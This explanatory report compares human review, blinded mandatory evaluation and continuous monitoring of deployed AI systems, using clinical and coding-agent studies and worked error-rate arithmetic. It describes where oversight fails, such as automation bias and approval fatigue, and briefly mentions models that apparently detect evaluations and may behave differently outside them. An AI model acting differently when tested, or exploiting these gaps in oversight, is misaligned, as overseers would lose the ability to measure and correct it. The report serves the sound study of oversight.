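# Combining human review, blinded mandatory evaluation and continuous monitoring of AI systems

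## The three methods and the terms used to compare them

Oversight of an AI system after its release means finding out where it goes wrong and responding to what is found. The system may be a program that marks suspected bleeding on head scans, a chatbot that answers customers, or an agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. There are three main ways to look for errors. In human review, people who see the AI's output in the course of their work accept, correct or reject it, and may report problems. In blinded mandatory evaluation, experts record the right answer to each case in a chosen sample without seeing the AI's answer, and someone then compares the two. In continuous monitoring, software tracks the system's inputs, outputs, actions or outcomes during use and raises an alarm when a tracked quantity passes a set limit. Most of the measured evidence about these methods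 comes from medicine, and a smaller amount covers language models and agents.

### Four questions that separate the methods

The field has no settled vocabulary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that best practices, validated methods and common terms were all at an early stage. A scheme's name is therefore a poor guide to how it works. It is safer to ask who or what examines cases, which cases, when, and whether that person or system has seen the AI's answer.

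| | Human review | Blinded mandatory evaluation | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what looks? | People who work with the output | Experts assigned to the test | Software |
| At which cases? | Those that reach the reviewer, sometimes all | A sample picked by a fixed rule | All, or nearly all |
| When? | As each output arrives | On a schedule | Throughout use |
| Has the looker seen the AI's answer? | Yes | No | Yes, where outputs are among the data |

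In human review, a person checks the AI's output during ordinary work, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the AI's marks on it or a caseworker opens a benefits claim with a recommended decision attached. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes this review as potentially the most consequential moment for oversight, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Much of the reviewing now falls to ordinary users, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), since chatbot providers recommend that users check important answers and developers design agents to ask for approval as they work. Both professionals and ordinary users see the AI's answer while they judge it, which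 exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

In a mandatory evaluation, a rule selects the cases, so no one has to suspect an error before a case is checked. In a random sample, an error that no one noticed is as likely to be included as one that led to a complaint. "Blinded" means here that the experts labelling the cases do not see the AI's answer. It does not refer to whether anyone knows that a test is under way.

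A proposal for British hospitals comes close to such a test. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* deals with AI systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist. Once radiologists stop reporting these X-rays, hospitals lose the discrepancy audits they used to check the quality of reporting. Radiologists could instead report a random selection of the images that the AI had called normal. This would be a test on a sample, but blinding it would take more work, because a radiologist who knows how the hospital picks the images also knows that the AI called all of them normal. The hospital could hide the AI's answers by mixing in images that the AI had called abnormal, which would also let the test find the opposite mistake, healthy patients whom the AI had flagged.

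Continuous monitoring covers the most cases but usually provides the least information about each. The software can record that this month's scans are darker than last month's, that the share of positive results has doubled, or that an agent has opened a file outside its task. None of these facts establishes whether a particular output was wrong. Some organisations add an AI judge, a model that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. A judge that runs automatically on live outputs counts as continuous monitoring, even though its verdicts look like a human reviewer's.

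### Mixed schemes, and the word "monitoring"

Real schemes combine these methods, often without naming them separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find acute bleeding on head scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review the AI's flags and make the urgent decisions. A senior radiologist audits those decisions, clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's behaviour, and software records the diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. This scheme includes human review and continuous monitoring, but the audit would count as blinded evaluation only if the senior radiologist read the scans without seeing the AI's result.

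*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, combines the methods differently. An automated evaluation scores each output, and a person reviews any that score below a set boundary before anyone acts on them. People also periodically review a representative sample of all outputs to find failures that the automated evaluation does not yet cover. The sample resembles a blinded evaluation in its selection and timing, but the strategy does not require reviewers to write down their own answers first, so on the fourth question it falls under human review. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature survey, likewise found that many studies keep people in the loop where automated checks cannot give enough confidence. It describes a need for "selective human oversight" but leaves open which cases people should see and who should see them.

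The word "monitoring" can refer to any of this. Rao and colleagues define it as "any type of measurement", potentially continuous, and their examples include tracking, evaluation and gathering information. A quarterly blinded test would qualify, and so would a count of complaints. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked whether continuous really means continuous, and another asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses the word just as broadly in its 2025 memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the heading of ongoing monitoring, it requires agencies to conduct testing and periodic human review of high-impact systems, where feasible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines AI performance monitoring in its glossary as the regular collection and analysis of data on a deployed system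 to evaluate its performance. This definition covers analysis by either a person or a program.

"Human oversight" has a similar problem. Gaube and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They divide it into a real-time layer, a systemic layer in which developers follow the system's behaviour across many cases, and a compliance layer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also starts from supervision by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system, but it excludes monitoring the system's performance, even if the same person does it. A developer who studies a chart of the system's behaviour every week is therefore performing human oversight under the 2026 definition but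 not under the 2024 one, although Markus Langer and Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers. This report uses "human review" more narrowly than either definition of oversight, to mean people dealing with individual outputs in the course of their work.

### Labels, ground truth and rates

A label is an expert's recorded judgment of the right answer for one case. Ground truth is the best available answer for that case, against which people check the AI's output. FDA treats "ground truth" as a synonym for "reference standard", meaning the best available method for establishing the true state of the thing under examination. For a scan, ground truth might be one radiologist's label, the majority view of three radiologists, or the result of a later biopsy, and any of these can be mistaken. Careful experts may also disagree, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* lists different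 interpretations of correctness among the difficulties of relying on expert review.

In daily use most outputs have no label at all, because nobody has paid an expert to produce one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) names this scarcity as a main obstacle to checking medical AI after release. It is the reason why two quantities that sound alike are so hard to tell apart in practice:

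- error rate = wrong outputs ÷ all outputs
- catch rate = wrong outputs that a method detects ÷ all wrong outputs

The error rate describes the AI system, while the catch rate describes a method of oversight. Statisticians would call the catch rate "sensitivity", but medical papers also use that word for the share of sick patients an AI identifies, which is a property of the AI.

A false alarm is a correct output that a method flags as wrong. The term also covers an alert when nothing has really changed, such as when monitoring software reports a shift in the patients that turns out to be caused by a holiday week.

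A blind spot is a kind of error that a method cannot detect, or detects rarely, however long it runs. An ordinary miss is an error that the method overlooks once but will probably catch if it keeps recurring. Suppose that reviewers have a 40% chance of noticing each instance of some error, independently of the other instances. The chance that they miss the first five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so they will very probably notice at least one, and someone can then look into the cause. If the error lies in their blind spot, say because the scan itself does not show the disease, their chance of noticing each instance stays near zero, even after hundreds of instances. Detecting it reliably requires a different method or different information.

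### A constructed example

The following figures are invented. They describe no real product, and their only purpose is to keep the arithmetic simple.

An AI system handles 10,000 cases a week, and 1% of its outputs are wrong. That makes 100 wrong outputs and 9,900 correct ones. Reviewers see every output. They catch 40% of the wrong outputs, and they mistakenly override 3% of the correct ones. A week of human review then looks like this:

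| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override | 40 | 297 | 337 |
| Reviewers accept | 60 | 9,603 | 9,663 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Automated monitoring runs on the same cases and catches 50% of the wrong outputs, or 50 a week. The overlap between these 50 and the 40 that the reviewers caught is not specified, nor is the number of false alarms.

Because there are 99 correct outputs for every wrong one, even a false-alarm rate of 3% produces more than seven mistaken overrides for every justified one. Only about 12% of overrides fall on real errors. A manager who took the number of overrides for the number of errors would estimate the error rate at 3.4%, more than three times the true figure.

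Suppose now that the manager investigates all 337 overrides and confirms that 40 were justified. The error rate is still unknown. The system could have made 100 errors, of which reviewers caught 40%, or 50 errors, of which they caught 80%, or 400 errors, of which they caught 10%. The number of confirmed errors is the product of the number of cases, the error rate and the catch rate, so the manager can't calculate the error rate without knowing the catch rate. The same is true of the 50 errors that monitoring catches.

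Blinded evaluation has no catch rate in this example because it is used to estimate the error rate. It can find only the errors in its sample. If experts labelled a random 200 of the week's cases, they would find two wrong outputs on average. The sample also includes cases that nobody flagged, so the share of errors in it estimates the error rate without depending on what the reviewers or the software noticed.

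### Why one error rate measured before release is not enough

Even if a developer measures the error rate thoroughly before release, the figure may not fit real use even on the first day. Rao and colleagues note that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, and researchers have found some instances of models detecting an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside it. For medical devices, FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks can establish a baseline, but their design does not allow them to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

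The other difficulty is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or error rate. The cases can change even when the model does not. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift from concept drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, as when a laboratory buys new instruments and its readings shift. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when doctors adopt new treatment guidelines.

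A change in the mix of cases can change the error rate even when the model stays the same. Suppose the system in the example is wrong on 0.5% of routine cases and 5.5% of difficult ones, and a tenth of its cases are difficult. Its error rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1%. If the hospital next door closes and the share of difficult cases rises to a fifth, the error rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5.5%, or 1.5%, and the number of wrong outputs rises from 100 to 150 a week.

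Users also change. FDA says that their behaviour and the way a device fits into their workflow can affect how a system performs in practice. A tool tested with specialists may later be used by trainees, who give it different cases and notice different mistakes. One participant in the NIST workshops observed that the stakes depend on who is actually using the system, such as children or doctors.

The model can also change, because vendors release new versions quickly. Workshop participants said it was difficult to make sure that an organisation could monitor new features before using them. OMB's memorandum defines a "significant modification" as an update, or a change in the conditions of use, that alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. OMB wants agencies to reassess the impact of high-impact systems after such a change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment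 Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools came with a plan for surveillance after release.

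## Human review: what reviewers notice and what they miss

In a single review, a person judges the AI's output, accepts or overrides it, and sometimes records a reason. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient comes to harm and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

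So even a doctor who has noticed an error has reasons not to act on it. Reviewers can also fail by not looking closely, by reaching the wrong judgment even when they do, or by correcting an error without telling anyone. A remedy for one of these failures may have no effect on the others.

### What reviewers can add

The endocrinologist knows much about the patient that the AI doesn't. The doctor can also step in before anyone puts a needle into the nodule, whereas a blinded test next month would come too late for this patient. If the doctor writes down the reason for overriding the tool, the developer can learn what kind of mistake it makes, which they couldn't learn from an alarm about a rising number of positive results.

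People can also object to failures that nobody had thought to list. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for the user. The participants' ideas of a correct result were often subjective and changed as the agent worked. A test written in advance would have measured the agent against criteria that some users no longer held. For this reason, the researchers expect user review to remain critical even as models improve.

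Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) hints that people review more critically when the question concerns their own intentions. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. A rejected plan need not contain an error, since the user may have wanted something else, but only the user can say what they wanted.

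The best evidence that reviewers catch errors that automated checks miss comes from a programming experiment. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a written requirement or failed on an unusual input but still passed the automated checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%.

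Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average hides at least one defect that participants rarely fixed.

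### When review makes the result worse

Reviewers can catch some errors and still be less accurate than if they had accepted every output, because they also reject correct ones. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and then questioned a chatbot, an older OpenAI model whose direct answers were right on exactly three of the four questions. They knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the chatbot's direct answers.

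The shortfall arose because participants introduced more errors than they corrected. Each participant had one question that the chatbot got wrong when asked directly, and participants answered 72 of these 192 correctly. To reach 71% overall, they must have answered about 18% of the questions that the chatbot got right incorrectly. Out of every 100 questions, then, they corrected about 9 errors and introduced about 13. The figure of 72 somewhat overstates the reviewers' success, because in 20 of those conversations the chatbot itself switched to the right answer. In another 40, participants drew contradictions out of it or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways.

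The same balance applies to the constructed example, where reviewers override 40 wrong outputs and 297 correct ones a week. If every override replaced the AI's answer with its opposite, review would raise the number of wrong results from 100 to 357. It would reduce errors only if reviewers overrode fewer than about 0.4% of correct outputs. An override that leads to a second opinion or another scan does much less damage, so whether review helps depends heavily on what happens after an override.

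Human review also depends on whether the reviewer is better at the task than the AI. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with a more hopeful result, in which people with a chatbot beat both unaided people and the chatbot alone. They concluded that participants' own knowledge probably contributed to that success. Participants could answer the questions they knew and defer to the chatbot on the rest, but this strategy helps less as models surpass their reviewers' knowledge.

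### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how doctors respond to bad advice from a chatbot. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in the abilities and limits of language models. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. The graders did not know which group each physician was in.

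Physicians who received error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of an individual error, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, a 14-point gap over six cases means a 28-point gap over the three with errors. But both groups had the chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice, and part of the gap may come from missing useful help rather than from following errors. A third group working without AI would have separated these two effects.

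In an earlier study, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers were about 80% accurate when the suggestion was right and about 20% accurate when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 46%, so experience gave them some protection but far from enough.

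Extra time and money don't necessarily solve the problem. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to check the AI's answers to 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question and $17.50 in pay. The AI was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers' final answers were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on their group. After their research, they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, would explain this. Someone who has read the AI's answer may look for support for it and usually finds some.

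### Rare errors, long sessions and heavy workloads

If 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 a day will see one error a day on average. Most careful checks will find nothing, and accepting everything would be right 99% of the time. An AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described the result: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

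Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a study in which a coding agent repeatedly asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

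Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It published the study to support replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which an automated classifier screens commands, as the default on several plans. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. Sessions with more than 50 requests may also have differed from short ones in ways other than fatigue, such as task or person. The drop from 17% to 5% is therefore only suggestive. The low overall figure is better supported, at least for people in a test environment.

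A visible failure can make reviewers more attentive, but perhaps not for long. In the Python experiment, some tasks had a defect that made the automated checks visibly fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a task, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from six people, and two or three more catches would have changed the result. Across the experiment, participants caught about 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one.

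Reviewers are also poor judges of their own success. Participants gave confidence ratings for 43 of the silent defects they missed, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking, so counting clicks and keystrokes would be a bad way to measure a reviewer's diligence.

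Careful reading of this kind takes a lot of time. In the constructed example, spending two minutes on each of the 10,000 weekly cases would take 333 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Agents add to this work because they produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

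Many users respond by reviewing less. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it even more freedom. These users may still look at the finished work, but they have given up the chance to stop an action before it happens.

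### Errors that reviewers notice but do not report

A reviewer may notice an error and leave no record of it. One participant using Magentic-UI spotted a mistake and decided it was acceptable. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed a person who described long exchanges with an AI, mostly replies such as "this did not work, fix this". Such replies may correct the error, but nobody outside the conversation learns of it. In a hospital, the paperwork that comes with an override gives doctors another reason to keep a doubt to themselves.

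Suppose reviewers in the constructed example report a quarter of the errors they catch. The manager then receives 10 reports a week about a system that makes 100 errors. If the reports fall to five, the system may have improved, the reviewers may have become less attentive, or they may have grown tired of filling in the form.

Experiments usually score whether participants got the answer right, so they reveal little about how common this is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a wider gap in the research, which is mostly conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

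### Testing the remedies

Training is the most obvious remedy, but the trial in Pakistan gives reason to doubt that it is enough. All 44 physicians had taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Because both groups were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Feedback on a reviewer's own mistakes may do more than a general course. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Their confidence hardly changed. Everyone had both this feedback and more practice by the second round, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

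Explanations help reviewers catch an AI's errors less than one might expect. They are meant to help a doctor recognise bad reasoning by showing what the AI relied on. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. When the clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, their accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

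Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues got a similar result with agents. They built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. With it, participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident the agent was right. Across the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

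Showing reviewers arguments for both possible answers looks more promising than showing them an explanation of one. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the chatbot's case for each answer before questioning the chatbot. Compared with the other participants, they moved less towards the chatbot's own answer and did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit on the questions the chatbot had got wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

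Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of 72 physicians trained in AI, in which the advice for three of six cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

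The traffic light combined the ratings of three other language models, so it gave physicians new information about each case as well as a prompt to pay attention. In this report's terms, the researchers added AI judges to human review. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much either contributed. If all three models made the same error, the light would be green, and a reviewer who had learned to trust it might look less closely than before.

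Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. This should stop them from anchoring, or settling near the first answer they see. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the idea with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, compared with 75% for those using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better.

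However, this result is limited evidence about catching errors. The AI alone scored close to 90%, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice. Using good advice is also a problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, found that physicians with a language model did no better than physicians without one and worse than the model alone. To test whether judging first protects against bad advice, researchers would have to combine it with deliberate errors like those in the Pakistani trial.

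Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the physician. When physicians judged first, they pasted their answers into the system, and in 48% of a sample of these cases the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The system has to hide the reviewer's judgment from the AI and the AI's judgment from the reviewer, or their agreement will be very weak evidence that they are right. Judging first also means that reviewers must assess every case fully without help, which takes away much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

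### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It assumes that doctors already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in systems whose workings they can't see.

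*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that reviewing gets harder the longer people do it. Its argument goes back to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983: as a machine takes over more of a task, the operator loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. The paper argues that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to how they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent needs the user to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The distinction is fair, but the experiments described above lasted a few weeks at most, so they can't establish whether reviewers lose skill over months or years.

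Neither work proposes removing people altogether, and the evidence would not support doing so. Reviewers caught 28 silent defects that had passed every automated check. Anthropic's results are less favourable to human reviewers. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and human testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

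On present evidence, it is hard to defend letting a hospital or regulator treat human review as the final safeguard without measuring how well it works, though this is disputed. Testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, participants questioning a chatbot recovered from 38% of its wrong answers, and programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. These figures come from artificial tasks. A specialist working in a familiar field may do much better, but a hospital has no basis for assuming so unless it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch.

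### Why a steady override rate can mislead

The override rate, which is the share of all outputs that reviewers override, is not enough to judge the quality of review because it combines three quantities. The software often records this rate already, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes watching for a decline in disagreement as a possible sign that reviewers are giving in rather than that the agent is getting better.

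Suppose an AI system produces N outputs. The number of wrong ones is N × error rate, and reviewers override a share of these equal to their catch rate. The number of correct ones is N × (1 − error rate), and reviewers override some of these by mistake, at the false-override rate. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

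In the constructed example, the override rate is 0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99 × 0.03, or 3.37%. If the error rate doubles and reviewers become half as good at catching errors, the override rate becomes 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 3.34%.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 40 | 40 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 297 | 294 |
| All overrides | 337 | 334 |
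| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 | 160 |

A manager would see three fewer overrides in a week, much less than the usual weekly variation, but the number of errors that pass through review has risen from 60 to 160. If the organisation used the reviewers' final decisions as ground truth, the AI would appear to have improved slightly.

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If tired reviewers catch 20% of errors instead of 40% and override 1.5% of correct outputs instead of 3%, the override rate halves to about 1.7% even though the AI hasn't changed. The formula also shows why Anthropic's 97% approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence of inattention. If nearly all requests are safe, an attentive user will approve nearly all of them. Testers' responses to the dangerous commands planted in their sessions are much better evidence.

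Rearranging the formula gives the error rate in terms of the other quantities:

error rate = (override rate − false-override rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-override rate)

This formula is of limited use because small errors in its inputs can greatly change the estimate. With the original figures, it correctly returns 1%, but if the manager believes the false-override rate is 3.2% when it is really 3%, the estimate falls below 0.5%. If reviewers override right and wrong outputs equally often, the denominator is zero and the override rate contains no information about the error rate. Planted errors can help estimate the catch rate, but to estimate the false-override rate, someone must establish which of the overridden outputs were correct.

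## Blinded mandatory evaluation: how a test is run

Neither override counts nor error reports reveal the error rate, but an organisation can estimate it with a blinded mandatory evaluation. The procedure has seven steps, each guarding against a particular error.

### The seven steps

The organisation first writes down what counts as an error and what result the system needs to pass. If it waits until the results are in, it can pick whichever definition gives a good score. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can depend on the definition. The Houston Forensic Science Center slipped 51 mock cases into the work of its own firearms examiners, who had to decide whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they called about 40% of their comparisons "inconclusive"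 even though the items had a known origin. The laboratory accepts an inconclusive result when the marks are too poor to decide, so it recorded no errors. If it had counted every inconclusive result as an error, the same answers would have given an error rate of about 40%.

Next, someone draws cases at random from everything the system handled, including cases that nobody flagged. In the constructed example, the true error rate was 1%, but experts would find 12% of outputs wrong if they labelled only those that reviewers had overridden, and 0.6% if they labelled only those that reviewers had accepted. The organisation may also want extra cases from dangerous categories. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) advises analysing these separately, since mixing them in would distort the overall rate. The article is about AI judges in medicine,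 but most of its advice on testing applies equally to the systems that the judges grade.

The third step is to hide the AI's answer from the experts, along with anything that gives it away, such as marks on an image, a place near the top of a priority list or a report that a colleague wrote with the AI's help. If an expert accepts a wrong answer from the AI, that error becomes part of the ground truth, and the comparison counts the AI's output as correct. This makes the system look better than it is, and labelling more cases in the same way doesn't correct the bias.

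Two or more experts then label each case without seeing each other's answers. With only one expert, that person's mistakes count against the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of yes-or-no cases and the expert on 2%, independently of each other. They will disagree on 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% of cases, or nearly 3%, so the measured error rate will be nearly three times the true one. Some studies use many more experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a model for detecting eye disease whose developers checked it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

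When the experts disagree, they follow a method that the organisation chose beforehand, such as a discussion or a third opinion. Whoever settles the disagreement should still not see the AI's answer, because it could influence their decision. The organisation also keeps the original labels, because a record of final answers alone makes every case look clear-cut.

Someone unseals the AI's answers only at this point and compares them with the labels, counting missed findings and wrong flags separately. The organisation then acts on the result by repairing the system, restricting its use or withdrawing it. Deciding in advance which result would trigger which response makes a bad result harder to explain away.

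### Why the test has to be mandatory

Reviewers don't report every error they notice, so voluntary reports can't replace a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that hospitals probably can't rely on such reports to check an AI that works without a radiologist, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, cite evidence that explicit customer feedback can also be sparse and come mostly from a small group of users.

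A voluntary test has a similar problem even if experts do the labelling. A busy department may skip the month in which it installed new scanners, or an expert may put off difficult cases and never label them. The remaining cases are the convenient ones and no longer form a random sample. In a mandatory test, the organisation must therefore run the test on schedule, and the experts must label every case in the sample or record why they could not.

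Forensic laboratories must already put their staff through regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, as *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* explains. It compares these tests to checking an instrument's calibration. Failing the check undermines any claim to accuracy, but passing it does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field.

### A brain-scan audit that came close

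Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, report a test that follows many of these steps. They tested qER, a program that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Medica, a British company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals, uses qER to help the radiologists and prioritise scans. The radiologists who originally reported the scans could see qER's flags and an image marking the suspected bleed.

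An internal tool randomly selected 1,416 of 27,432 scans from 44 hospitals over four months. Removing duplicates left 1,315. The pool contained only scans that qER had successfully analysed, so the audit could not measure how often the program failed to process a scan.

Thirty radiologists with an average of 13 years' experience did the auditing. One auditor examined each scan, and nobody audited their own earlier report. Auditors looked at the original scan first, then at the colleague's report and the AI's image, and then recorded on a form whether they agreed with the AI's finding. They could form their own view from the scan, but they could also revise it before writing anything down. Pettet and colleagues call the review unblinded and accept that this may have biased it. Medica could remove much of this risk by making auditors record whether they see a bleed before they can open the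 AI's image or the earlier report.

| | Auditor found bleeding | Auditor found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged bleeding | 96 | 69 | 165 |
| AI did not | 16 | 1,134 | 1,150 |
| Total | 112 | 1,203 | 1,315 |

The AI found 85.7% of the bleeds (95% confidence interval 77.8% to 91.6%), and 42% of its flags were wrong. These figures are more useful than the AI's overall agreement with the auditors, which was 93.5%. Most patients had no bleed, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the auditors on 91.5% of scans.

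The auditors also recorded likely reasons for the errors. Nine of the 16 missed bleeds were subarachnoid (in the space around the brain), and the auditors described eight of these as small or tiny. They considered none of the 16 significant. Of the wrong flags, 21 came from scans blurred by movement and 15 from tumours that resembled fresh blood. A radiologist who knows this can be more sceptical of a flag on a blurred scan.

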